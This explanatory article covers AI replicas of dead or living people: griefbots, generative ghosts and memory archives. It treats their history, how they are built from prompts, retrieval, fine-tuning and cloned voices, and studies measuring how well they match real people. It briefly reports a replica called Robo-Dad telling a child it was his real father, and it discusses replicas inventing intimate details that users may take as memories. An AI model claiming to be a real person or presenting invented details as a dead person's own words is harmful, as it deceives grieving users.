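# What AI replicas, griefbots and memory archives preserve of a person

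## What are AI replicas, griefbots and memory archives?

An AI replica is a computer program that answers questions as a particular person would. That person, called the original, may be living or dead. A replica of a dead person used by people who knew them is usually called a griefbot; deadbot, thanabot and generative ghost mean much the same. A memory archive is older and simpler. It is a collection of the letters, diaries, messages, photographs and recordings a person leaves, kept so that others can look through them, and it generates nothing new. Companies now sell replicas, archives and products that fall between the two to the dying and the bereaved, and news reports tend to describe them all as AI versions of the dead.

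### Archives, recorded answers and replicas

Fredric Kurzweil, a conductor who fled Vienna in 1938 and died in New York in 1970, kept almost everything after he reached America. *Chatbots of the dead*, by Kurzweil and Story, lists lectures, concert programmes, newspaper clippings, private journals, and letters he wrote and received. His son Ray kept it all in a storage unit for fifty years. The collection was an archive in the plain sense, because anyone with the key could look up what Fred had written in a given letter but could not ask the collection a question and get an answer.

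HereAfter AI, an app that the journalist James Vlahos launched in 2021, prompted people to record spoken stories while they were alive, and relatives could later ask about those stories aloud. In HereAfter's own example, a relative asks "What is your earliest memory?", sees a picture of the speaker's childhood home and hears the speaker's recorded voice recall playing in the backyard with a red ball. StoryFile does the same with video. Customers film answers to long lists of questions, and the company says its software responds to each visitor with the best answer it has.

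Because StoryFile plays back recorded clips, speakers have to record replies in advance. When Peter Listro, aged 83 and ill with blood cancer, sat for StoryFile, a producer had him record stock phrases such as "I love you too" and "bye for now", according to Tikvah (2026). Such a system can choose the wrong clip or have no clip that fits, but it cannot attribute to speakers a sentence they never said.

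A replica can produce messages that the person never wrote. Project December, a website by the game designer Jason Rohrer, lets customers supply material from a dead person and then chat with a program that composes its own replies. Its best-known user, Joshua Barbeau, exchanged messages with a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica, eight years after her death. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* annotates Jason Fagone's *San Francisco Chronicle* series about Barbeau.

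A language model writes these replies. Engineers train it on a huge amount of text by many people, and it becomes good at estimating which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a passage. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and repeats. In an interview on the podcast CodeNewbie, Rohrer said, "all it does is complete text." Before anyone adapts it to an individual, the model is called a base model. If a user gives it a description of a dead uncle, some of his messages and a new question, the most likely continuation is something that such a man might have written. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies digital immortality at the University of Cambridge, likewise explains in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones* that the avatar's words are a prediction of how the person would react in that context.

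A replica therefore needs no special product and hardly any archive. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) made griefbots for 16 bereaved people with ordinary GPT-4. Each participant supplied a short description of the dead person's character, way of communicating and relationship with the participant, but no store of letters or recordings. A researcher pasted the description into ChatGPT with an instruction about how to speak, then relayed messages by hand between the participant and the model.

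Kurzweil and Story call chatbots that play back a person's own sentences "selective" and those that compose new ones "generative". They point out that a builder can combine the two, for instance by adding a little generated text to link the person's own sentences smoothly. A reader then cannot tell which sentences the dead person wrote unless the designer marks them.

### From the Roman bot to the market of 2026

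The history usually starts with Roman Mazurenko, a tech entrepreneur in his early thirties who was struck and killed by a car in Moscow on 28 November 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda ran a company developing a messaging app, and she had thousands of his texts, going back to 2008. According to Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead*, she asked his friends and relatives for theirs too, removed what was too personal and, with the help of computer scientists, built a bot that replied in his style. The first version only selected from lines Mazurenko had written, but later versions composed new ones.

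Mazurenko's mother said she was getting to know her son better by reading what he had thought about different subjects, according to an extract from Casey Newton's 2016 report printed by Longreads (2016). She also said that the bot "gives the illusion that he's here now". She could have learned about his views from his old messages without a bot, but the illusion of presence depended on getting a reply. Kuyda released the bot to the public, and *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) records mixed reactions among Mazurenko's friends and family.

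In the spring of 2016, Vlahos learned that his father John had lung cancer and began to record their conversations. Twelve 90-minute sessions produced 91,970 words, or about 203 printed pages. He had planned to write a commemorative book, but instead he built a "Dadbot" using software for scripting fictional characters' dialogue. The idea later grew into HereAfter. In 2018, Ray Kurzweil and his daughter Amy digitised Fred's papers and made "Fredbot", which answered only in sentences Fred had written.

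Most commercial ventures of those years had little to show. Nowaczyk-Basińska, who came across the start-up Eterni.me as a student, recalls that companies then "sold promise" and that there is now a real product. The change came from large language models. Barbeau's conversations became news in 2021, and OpenAI cut off Project December's access to GPT-3 over concerns about bots that mimic real people without consent. The site continued with its own models. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes how replicas spread after that. Chinese firms offered a moving, speaking avatar made from a photograph for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars. The company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, deliver a speech months after he died. In 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video in which Chris Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage killing,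 addressed the man who had shot him. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that Pelkey's family made the video and that his sister, Stacey Wales, was still discussing it on a Harvard panel in late 2026.

It is harder to say how large the business has become. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) describes a growing market, but the specialist firms look small and not very secure. You, Only Virtual, one of the better-known firms, has only thousands of users. HereAfter announced in the summer of 2026 that it was closing. 小金牙 (2026), in *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (roughly, "Using AI to 'revive' family does not look like good business"), notes that StoryFile sought bankruptcy protection in 2024. Another firm, Eternos, has renamed itself Uare.ai and now targets living professionals who want to sell their expertise through an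 AI double, according to the same article. Public demand also seems limited. Beauchemin's *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’* (2026) cites a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to a griefbot after losing a partner.

Many people simulate someone they have lost on a general companion-chatbot platform instead of a griefbot service because it is cheaper and easier. The 2026 feature *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes Anthony, a 55-year-old lab technician who paid $30 to create a simulation of his late cousin on one such platform, Botify. He entered the cousin's personality, their shared memories and some pictures. Griefbot companies' customer figures don't include these users, so they understate how many people talk to simulations of the dead, by an amount nobody has measured.

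### Who makes a replica, and in whose voice it speaks

Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder use the term "generative ghost", which is somewhat narrower than "griefbot". It covers AI agents that represent a dead person and can produce new material in character. Some might also carry out tasks or even earn an income for the heirs. The term excludes bots like Fredbot, which only repeat existing material. Morris and Brubaker describe seven dimensions along which designers can vary generative ghosts.

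They call the first of these provenance, meaning who made or authorised the ghost. A first-party ghost is the work of the person it represents. CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief* recounts how Michael Bommer, terminally ill with colon cancer, planned his after his wife told him how much she would miss being able to ask him things. A third-party ghost is the work of someone else, with or without permission. Barbeau's and Anthony's were third-party ghosts, as was the avatar that fans made of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, which outraged his parents. Some cases are harder to classify. Listro recorded his own answers, but his son had persuaded him to do it.

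The material depends partly on who supplies it. People who record themselves choose what to tell and what to leave out, while relatives use whatever they have, much of it addressed to them. Justin Harrison, who founded You, Only Virtual around the time of his mother's illness, said in the same feature that he did not want a universal version of her. He asked, "How do I build my mom, for me?"

The deployment timeline, meaning whether the system is first used before or after the person's death, is closely tied to provenance. Jason Gowin, a comedian in Pennsylvania, made a replica of himself during a run of serious illness in the family. He is alive, and his ten-year-old son chats with the replica, "Robo-Dad", a few times a week. Morris and Brubaker call such a system a generative clone, which becomes a ghost when the person it replicates dies.

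The dimension that bears most directly on survival is what they call the anthropomorphism paradigm. A ghost designed as a *reincarnation* speaks as the dead person, and one designed as a *representation* speaks about them. Manning and colleagues illustrate the difference with "I love tulips" and "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip." Tense, name and the claims a ghost is allowed to make matter as well as pronouns. When the boy asked Robo-Dad whether it was his real father, it answered yes, and his parents had to instruct it not to. When Vlahos's Dadbot was asked where it was, it replied that "as a bot" it supposed it was on a server in San Francisco.

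In the experiment by Manning and colleagues, each participant tried both the first-person and third-person ghosts for about twenty minutes each. They preferred the first person for its immediacy, but the wording made less difference than the researchers had expected. According to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, when a third-person ghost asked whether the user wanted their grandpa's advice, the user would reply to "Grandpa" directly. Third-person wording therefore does not guarantee that users will keep in mind the difference between the ghost and the person it represents, though the study cannot show how common this is because it had only 16 participants, all willing to try such a system.

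The other four dimensions are easier to state:

- Multiplicity: there may be one ghost or several, each for a different audience. Robo-Dad once gave Gowin's son a lewd joke from his father's stand-up act. The words were authentic, but Gowin had meant them for adults.
- Cutoff date: a ghost may stay as the person was at death or go on changing. A replica of a dead child could remain a child for ever, or "age".
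- Embodiment: a ghost may be text on a screen, or have a body in the form of a robot or a virtual-reality figure.
- Representee type: the dead individual may be a human being or an animal, such as a family pet.

### Five things that "preserving a person" can mean

People who make or buy these systems often say that the systems preserve someone. This can mean at least five different things, and John Vlahos's recordings are a convenient example for distinguishing them.

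One is keeping the records, which a plain archive does without AI. The audio files and the 203 pages of transcript will last as long as someone stores them and can open them.

Another is keeping the person's manner, meaning their vocabulary, jokes, accent and typical reply length. The manner and the records can each survive without the other. Anthony gave his bot a description of his cousin but no body of the cousin's writing, and it still calls him "kiddo" and talks in a folksy drawl, though he never quite got the twang right.

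A program might reproduce John's tone perfectly and still be wrong about his opinions and dispositions, such as what he would have thought about an event after his death, or whether he would have forgiven a particular debt. To check the program's answers, a researcher needs to compare them with the original person's own, which only a living person can give.

John told his son stories from memory in 2016. He remembered much more than he told, and he could return to a story, correct it or connect it with another. A file containing one telling is a product of his memory on one afternoon. Whether it also contains the memory itself depends on what remembering is. Robo-Dad had a father's stories and questionnaires to draw on, but it told Gowin's ten-year-old son that he was fourteen.

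Finally, there is the conscious subject, who had the experiences and cared what happened next. Preserving John in this sense means that he himself is still there. Philosophers call this numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing rather than being exactly alike. Two copies of a photograph may be exactly alike, but they are still two copies. Anthony doesn't claim this kind of identity for his bot and says he is "just talking to a character". Harrison grants that his mother is "physiologically dead" but adds that in his perception she is "not all the way gone". His perception is evidence of what the replica does for him. However closely its replies resemble hers, we can't tell from them whether she still has experiences of her own without a theory of what makes someone the same person over time.

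## How is a replica built, and what is lost at each step?

Most of what a person says goes unrecorded, so a replica starts with a small part of the person's words. Some of the records are later lost, relatives hand over only some of what is left, and a language model can draw on only a fraction of that for any one answer. The model fills the gaps with plausible text.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented replica of the paper's lead author, then 29. The researchers tested whether his friends could tell it from him in a text chat. Because he was alive, he could collect the material himself, and he had the passwords to his own accounts, which gave the team more to work with than most bereaved families have.

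### How much of a life becomes a record

In *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) pooled data on 2,197 people who wore a small audio recorder during their daily lives. The recorder switched on at intervals, for instance for 30 seconds five times an hour. From the transcripts, they estimated that men speak 11,950 words a day on average and women 13,349, though individuals ranged from fewer than 100 to more than 120,000. Matthias Mehl, one of the researchers, puts the overall average at about 12,700 in Rajalakshmi's interview *Are we talking less?* (2026).

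For sixty years of adult life, from 20 to 80, that gives:

12,700 words a day × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 278 million words

The figure is rough, since Mehl and a colleague found that the daily average fell by about 338 words a year between 2005 and 2019. At the 2005 rate of some 16,000 words a day, the total would be 350 million. Still, the estimate is good enough to show how small the usual records are.

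An interview is one such record. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an automated interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to race in the United States. The average participant spoke 6,491 words, about half of what a person says in a day.

A long questionnaire records less about a person than its length suggests. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey of 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and many other topics, which took 2,058 Americans an average of 2.42 hours each. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the completed surveys to a language model. Each was about 128,000 characters long, or some 21,000 words. That is about 256 characters per question, far more than is needed to record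 a choice on a scale, so most of the text must be the wording of the questions. If every question had five options, each answer would carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, and all 500 answers would fit into about 145 bytes, the size of a sentence or two of plain text.

Messages are the largest source most people leave. The lead author's archive held 434,085 of them, from 2013 to 2024, and he had sent 38.9 percent, or about 169,000. If his messages averaged seven words, as messages did in the researchers' first round of chat experiments, he wrote about 1.2 million words. At the other extreme, the paragraph that a relative types into a griefbot service might run to a hundred words, all written by the relative.

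| Record | Source of the figures | The person's own words | Equivalent in talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of messages | Wellyanto and colleagues | about 1.2 million | about three months |
| Two-hour interview | Park and colleagues | 6,491 | about half a day |
| 500-question survey | Peng and colleagues | few, beyond some 500 answers | no direct equivalent |
| A relative's paragraph | assumed length of 100 words | none | none |

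Even the messages amount to only about 0.4 percent of the lifetime total. This compares only quantity, since people type things they wouldn't say, and vice versa. Mehl thinks texting may have replaced some of the lost talk, but he points out that speech often has a presence and tone that typed words lack.

### Why a large archive can still be a poor sample

Adding more text improves a replica by smaller and smaller amounts. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, their replicas lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on survey questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) found similar diminishing returns with replicas of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. The content of the text also matters, as the interviews helped most on questions that participants had happened to answer while talking about something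 else.

Coverage can be uneven. In the lead author's archive, Facebook Messenger supplied almost two thirds of the messages, while Tinder accounted for more than a quarter of the conversations but only 1.2 percent of the messages. Half of all conversations had five messages or fewer, and the longest had 10,004. He wrote to his family on iMessage and WhatsApp, which together held 23 percent of the messages, but he also used those apps with friends and coworkers. A model trained on the whole archive would therefore learn mostly how he wrote to a few friends on Messenger.

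Messages written to one correspondent for one purpose are a biased sample, and collecting more of them doesn't reduce the bias the way it would reduce random error. Another ten thousand of a man's messages to one friend would show more exactly how he wrote to that friend, but nothing new about how he spoke to his mother.

A person's text messages may leave out most of what they said to the people closest to them. In *Real-Life Language Use Across Different Interlocutors*, a study that recorded snippets of adults' daily conversations, the spouse was the other speaker in 56.9 percent of the recordings on average. Another 23.2 percent had several speakers, nearly always including the spouse. Couples who live together can argue and make up in person and use their phones for shopping lists. A widow who builds a griefbot from her husband's texts could therefore have thousands of messages that show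 very little of their marriage.

Some material is also lost during collection. Dating apps gave the lead author only the messages he had sent, so the other person's side of each exchange was missing. He deleted links, photographs and other media, and filtered out sensitive conversations by hand. He had good reason to do so, because the archive involved 2,949 other people who had not agreed to take part. But conversations about illness, love or shame are likely to be among the sensitive ones, and they may show more of a person than messages arranging lunch.

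When the person has died, someone else makes these choices. Eugenia Kuyda removed what she thought was too personal before she built the Roman Mazurenko bot. A relative who can't get into the dead person's accounts can export only their own, and so gets only what the person wrote to them or to groups they were both in.

A replica can also mix different periods of a person's life. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built replicas of a volunteer from more than ten years of private messages. Adding earlier years made the wording of the replies more like his until the history reached about eight years, after which the gains stopped and slightly reversed. The researchers suspect that old habits diluted newer ones. A family with forty years of letters would have to decide whether they want the man at 35 or at 75, because a replica built from all the letters may combine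 traits he never had at the same time.

### What a prompt can carry

The simplest way to build a replica is with a persona prompt, such as the short descriptions that Manning and colleagues pasted into ChatGPT for their griefbots. A prompt can also hold the person's own records. Park and colleagues pasted in the whole interview and told the model to answer each question "exactly as this person would". The prompt doesn't change the model, so the replica is gone once the text is removed.

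A short prompt describes little more than a social type. One participant's self-description mentions living in New York, coming from a working middle-class family, and liking sports, travel and restaurants. That description would fit millions of people, and in the experiment such paragraphs did no better than a list of age, race, gender and politics. Longer prompts hold more detail, but their form also matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann got more accurate answers by prompting with a person's past survey responses than with a written summary of those responses. They describe replicas of this kind as "by design a lossy representation", meaning that some detail is always lost.

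Manner is hard to convey this way. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, gave models 15 to 38 of a person's messages and found the replies too polished and too enthusiastic. The prompt for the lead author's replica included both real messages and a description of his writing habits, and the replica overdid those habits. Friends complained of too many emojis, and one noticed that it had used "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. Another said that the lead author did say "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation. A description can list a person's habits without conveying how often or when they appear.

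An archive of hundreds of thousands of messages rarely fits into a prompt, so builders use retrieval. They cut the archive into passages, and a program turns each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program converts it too and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness between two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

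cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A cosine of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means they have little in common. Guo and colleagues kept at most five passages, each with a cosine of at least 0.35.

Wellyanto and colleagues cut the lead author's messages into passages of 500 tokens, the words and pieces of words in which models process text. For each reply, the program fetched the 50 closest. The full prompt had about 31,000 tokens:

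- 25,000 of old messages
- 3,300 of autobiography, which he wrote in an hour
- 1,500 of instructions
- 600 on his writing style
- 400 of personality scores
- 130 on the state of the game

If his messages averaged seven words, his whole archive would come to roughly four million tokens, so more than 99 percent of it was absent whenever the model wrote a reply.

The passages a replica retrieves depend on how the question is worded. A daughter who asks "Were you proud of me?" may get the messages that contain the word "proud" and miss the one in which her father told a friend that he had driven four hours to hear her play. In the experiment, a friend recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had held a bachelor party. The replica received the same exchange but did not mention the city. In another game, it brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New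 York museum, for no apparent reason. The friend had to look it up and wasn't sure the man had ever been to New York.

Shi and colleagues also found that plain retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated memories. They had a language model summarise each conversation, group related summaries into larger episodes and then group the episodes under general headings, such as taking part in quiz competitions from 2018 to 2020. A program can find an event more easily by starting at the headings and working down to the detail, but the model wrote the headings and summaries. If a summary is wrong, the program uses the mistake in later replies just as it would use something the person wrote.

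### What fine-tuning absorbs

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder turns the message history into thousands of small exercises, each consisting of a conversation up to some point and the reply the person actually sent. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real replies more probable. In mathematical terms, it reduces the sum over all exercises of:

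−log p(actual reply | conversation so far)

Afterwards the model tends to write like the person even with none of their messages in the prompt.

Shi and colleagues found that 500 examples were enough to train a small model to match much larger ones that relied on prompts, at a computing cost of under five dollars. Their method, LoRA, which Guo and colleagues also used, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million numbers. At rank 4, the setting Guo and colleagues used, the correction to such a grid would have only 4 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 32,000 adjustable numbers.

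Fine-tuning can capture habits that turn up in thousands of messages, such as short replies or a favourite joke, but an event the person mentioned once probably leaves little trace. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where style matters, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences.

In their example, three models answered a question about what films and shows the volunteer likes. The fine-tuned model replied in his casual style that he was into mysteries and science fiction. An ordinary model with retrieval chose action and fantasy, naming *The Lord of the Rings*. A model with both fine-tuning and retrieval answered science fiction, "like Interstellar". All three used the same man's messages, and a stranger who talked to only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

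Fine-tuned models also pick up habits that the builder didn't intend. Those made by Shi and colleagues sometimes changed the subject abruptly. The researchers think the models learned this from real messages, in which people often break off to respond to events outside the conversation, such as a bus arriving.

### What a cloned voice carries

Voice-cloning software needs only a short recording. It extracts a numerical description of how the speaker sounds and uses that to read any text aloud. The words come from a separate source, usually a language model, so a cloned voice adds nothing to what the replica has on record about the person. A short clip also captures only part of a voice's range, so thirty seconds from a wedding speech won't include the way the speaker talked to a frightened child.

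Listeners seem to recognise a cloned voice without getting much of the speaker's personality from it. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate someone they knew, then an animated character that spoke in either that person's cloned voice or a stranger's. In a study of 17 students and their lecturer, the familiar voice brought the character's ratings for likability and agreeableness closer to the lecturer's. A larger study of 65 followers of online content creators found neither effect, and only extraversion showed a difference. Many listeners noticed both the resemblance and where the clone differed from the original.

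The characters had stiff faces and read out test sentences or trivia, so the result may understate the effect of hearing a dead parent's voice say a familiar phrase on the telephone. Part of that effect, though, would come from the phrase rather than the voice.

### What the base model fills in

The prompt and the fine-tuning will still lack most of what a user might ask about, but the model will answer anyway. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that when a description omits something relevant, the model makes assumptions, which often produce generic behaviour instead of that particular person's.

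Peng and colleagues tested how well a model can predict a person's answers without knowing anything about them. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how close they were to the real person's. Random answers scored 0.629, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and a model given the entire 500-question survey scored 0.748. Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from what the base model had already learned about people in general. Personal material helped more in a study by Park and colleagues, which used a newer model. Given both an interview and a survey, their replicas agreed with the real person on 73 percent of questions and with a generic replica on 64 percent.

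Guo and colleagues asked whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. He chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The fine-tuned model answered in his style, but without his opinion. It gave the generic reply that the question was a tough one and both had their own appeal, then asked what the other person thought. Because this filler comes from the base model, a company that replaces that model will also change the answers, even if the archive stays the same.

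### Quoted, paraphrased, extrapolated and invented answers

A replica's answers fall into four classes, according to how they relate to the records. Suppose, for example, that a man has died and his archive includes a 2016 message to his brother: "Leeds is too big for me. I only came for the job." The archive also shows that he spent most of his holidays by the sea. His daughter asks the replica the same question as before, whether he would rather live in a big city or a small town.

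| Class | The replica's answer | Basis in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | "Leeds is too big for me. I only came for the job." | The exact words |
| Paraphrased | "I never liked big cities. I was only in Leeds for work." | The same message, reworded |
| Extrapolated | "A small town by the sea. I'd have moved when I retired." | The message and the holidays |
| Invented | "A small town. I still think about that cottage we nearly bought in Whitby." | Nothing about a cottage or Whitby |

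Even the quotation needs care, because he wrote it to his brother in 2016, perhaps after a bad week, and may have grown fond of Leeds later. The paraphrase turns a complaint about one city into a lifelong dislike of cities in general. The extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody can ask him whether it is right. The invented answer is the most intimate of the four. A daughter might think she had forgotten the cottage, or that her parents had never told her about it, and the detail could become part of her own memories of him.

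How often each class occurs depends on the archive and the questions, but Park and colleagues provide a rough guide. For 200 of their participants, they had a language model check the full interview against 150 survey questions. For 10.5 percent of the questions, the participant had stated an answer that a replica could quote or paraphrase. For another 30.9 percent, the interview gave reasonable grounds for inferring an answer. For the remaining 58.6 percent, it contained neither an answer nor reasonable grounds for inferring one, but the replica still had to choose.

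The gaps were largest for opinions. The interviews contained, directly or by implication, the answers to 70 percent of questions about facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. These percentages may not hold for a griefbot, because bereaved relatives ask about other things, often private episodes that no interviewer would think to raise.

Extrapolations also vary in strength. One participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, so they almost certainly have no supervisor at work. Another described themselves as very liberal, and the model inferred a view on the death penalty. That inference is right only if the participant holds the typical liberal view, and people are often attached to the opinions their friends wouldn't expect.

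The replica's answers don't show which class they belong to, because it produces all four by calculating which words are likely to come next. A sentence copied from a letter and a sentence about a cottage in Whitby are both produced this way, and neither shows whether its words were likely because of the letter, the fine-tuning or the many novels with cottages in them that the base model was trained on. The instruction to speak as the dead person also makes the replica less likely to say it is guessing, since a father would not normally add that.

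Builders can instruct a model to be more cautious, with mixed results. Wellyanto and colleagues told theirs not to make up facts that nobody could verify. It seldom did, but it also rarely used the true facts it had. They also told it not to repeat messages, but friends still complained of repetition.

A more reliable method is to allow only quotations, as Ray and Amy Kurzweil did with Fredbot, but the replica then has no answer to most questions. A builder who uses retrieval can instead display the retrieved passages beside each reply, so the daughter could see the message about Leeds and notice that none of the passages mentioned Whitby. She would still have to judge whether the reply followed from them. A builder who uses fine-tuning has no passage to display, because training has blended the messages into the weights.

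## How closely does a replica behave like the person?

Researchers test how closely replicas match living people, whose own answers they can compare with the replica's. Most experiments use questionnaires, which produce thousands of answers that a computer can score but capture almost nothing of how a person talks. In a few others, someone who knows the person chats with a replica or reads its messages, then judges whether the messages came from the real person. A replica can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

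### Predicting a person's survey answers

After their two-hour interviews, the 1,052 Americans in the study by Park and colleagues answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion, family and work. They also took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then had a language model answer as each participant would. The latest revision of the study, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model.

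When participants answered 150 survey questions again two weeks later, they chose the same option in 79.5 percent of cases. Some had changed their minds, some misread a question, and some presumably had no settled view. Researchers often divide a replica's raw score by this consistency rate, because they consider it unfair to expect a replica to match people's answers more closely than people match their own.

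| Source of the answers | Matches with the person | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Replica given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Replica given the interview and a survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that uses no information about the individual and always picks the most common answer gets 75 percent, so the results in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look. A replica can also score above the retest figure. If a woman says yes to a question 80 percent of the time and researchers ask her twice, her two answers match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases, while a replica that always says yes matches her in 80 percent.

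Using the most common answer as the baseline is more informative. Knowing the individual can raise accuracy by about 20 points, from that baseline of 59.3 percent to an upper limit of 79.5 percent. Demographics added one point, the interview 10, and the interview and survey together 13.5, or two thirds of the possible gain. That is a substantial improvement, though much smaller than "92 percent" suggests.

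The figure of 85 percent quoted in many accounts of this research comes from the first version of the study, in 2024, and is a score divided by the participants' own consistency. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews had already covered the survey questions. In the latest revision, Park and colleagues report that they screened all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped. Three of the study's researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, after collecting the data but before making the later revisions.

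The participants' way of speaking added little to the replicas' accuracy. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary of what the person had said, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. A model can therefore reproduce many of a person's opinions from notes that don't record how they speak.

The replicas did much worse in the games. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another person. The researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each replica's choice was from the person's. A replica given only demographics was off by 0.27 on average, and one given the interview and survey by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between the two rounds. Two hours of someone's life story did not help predict what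 they would do with money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when something is at stake. A father who often told stories about generosity might leave a replica that talks generously, whatever he did with his own money.

Peng and colleagues, at Columbia University, set their replicas a harder task. They went back to people who had completed the 500-question survey and invited them to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The replicas, which the researchers call digital twins, had the old survey and had to answer the new questions. The researchers scored accuracy as:

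accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the replica's answer and the person's) ÷ (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the replica is off by 1 out of a possible 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The full replicas averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 that a model reached with no personal information. Replicas given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion, income and political party, scored 0.746, and the difference of 0.002 between them and the full replicas could easily be chance.

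For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the replicas' answers and the people's. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if there is no such relationship. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone and 0.08 for no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 percent of the differences between people, a share found by squaring the correlation.

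### Why "85 percent" and "0.20" are compatible

Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and a replica of each one answers 4.5. The replicas are off by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points, an average of 1 point out of a possible 6, so their accuracy is 0.833. But because they all give the same answer, nobody could use them to tell the four people apart. Two other sets of replicas show that the reverse can also happen, with replicas that are less accurate but better at telling people apart.

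| The four replicas' answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 0.833 | undefined, counted as 0 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.917 | 0.89 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.667 | 1.00 |

The last set puts the four people in the right order but is two points too low for each of them. The first set is more accurate, even though it uses no information about any of them.

Dividing by consistency raises the first set's score further. If two of the four people move by one point when they answer again, the average shift across all four is half a point and their accuracy against themselves is 0.917. The identical replicas then score 0.833 ÷ 0.917, or 91 percent. Replicas can therefore score a high percentage on this measure even when their correlation is near zero.

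In the Columbia studies, a question about feeling a lack of control produced a similar result. Replicas built from the full survey were much better than those built from demographics at showing which people felt more in control than others, with the correlation rising from 0.105 to 0.555. But their answers were hardly any closer to what each person had said, with accuracy rising only from 0.892 to 0.907.

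Researchers also calculate correlations in two ways. Peng and colleagues take one question and correlate the replicas' answers with the originals' across many people. They point out that Park and colleagues take one person and correlate the answers across many questions, which gives much higher figures. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their children than that they enjoy being stuck in traffic, so a replica that reproduces such general patterns will correlate well with almost any individual's answers. In the latest revision by Park and colleagues, replicas built from demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with their originals on the five main personality traits. But their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if the researchers had given every participant the average score.

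For a family, it matters more whether a replica captures how the person differed from other people. A daughter would want her father's replica to differ from a replica of any other retired engineer of his age, religion and politics. In the Columbia studies, the differences between replicas only weakly matched the differences between people.

Other studies have found stronger correlations, though the results depend heavily on the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann's replicas of 500 Germans reached a correlation as high as 0.59 on 183 questions held back from the household survey used to build them. Questions from one survey tend to be related, so someone's answers about their job and home probably reveal a lot about their answers to the held-back questions. The Columbia questions were new, and harder to predict by any method. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program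 on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question it had to predict, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of how people answer an unfamiliar question seems to depend on things that no personality survey records, such as their mood or how they happened to read the question.

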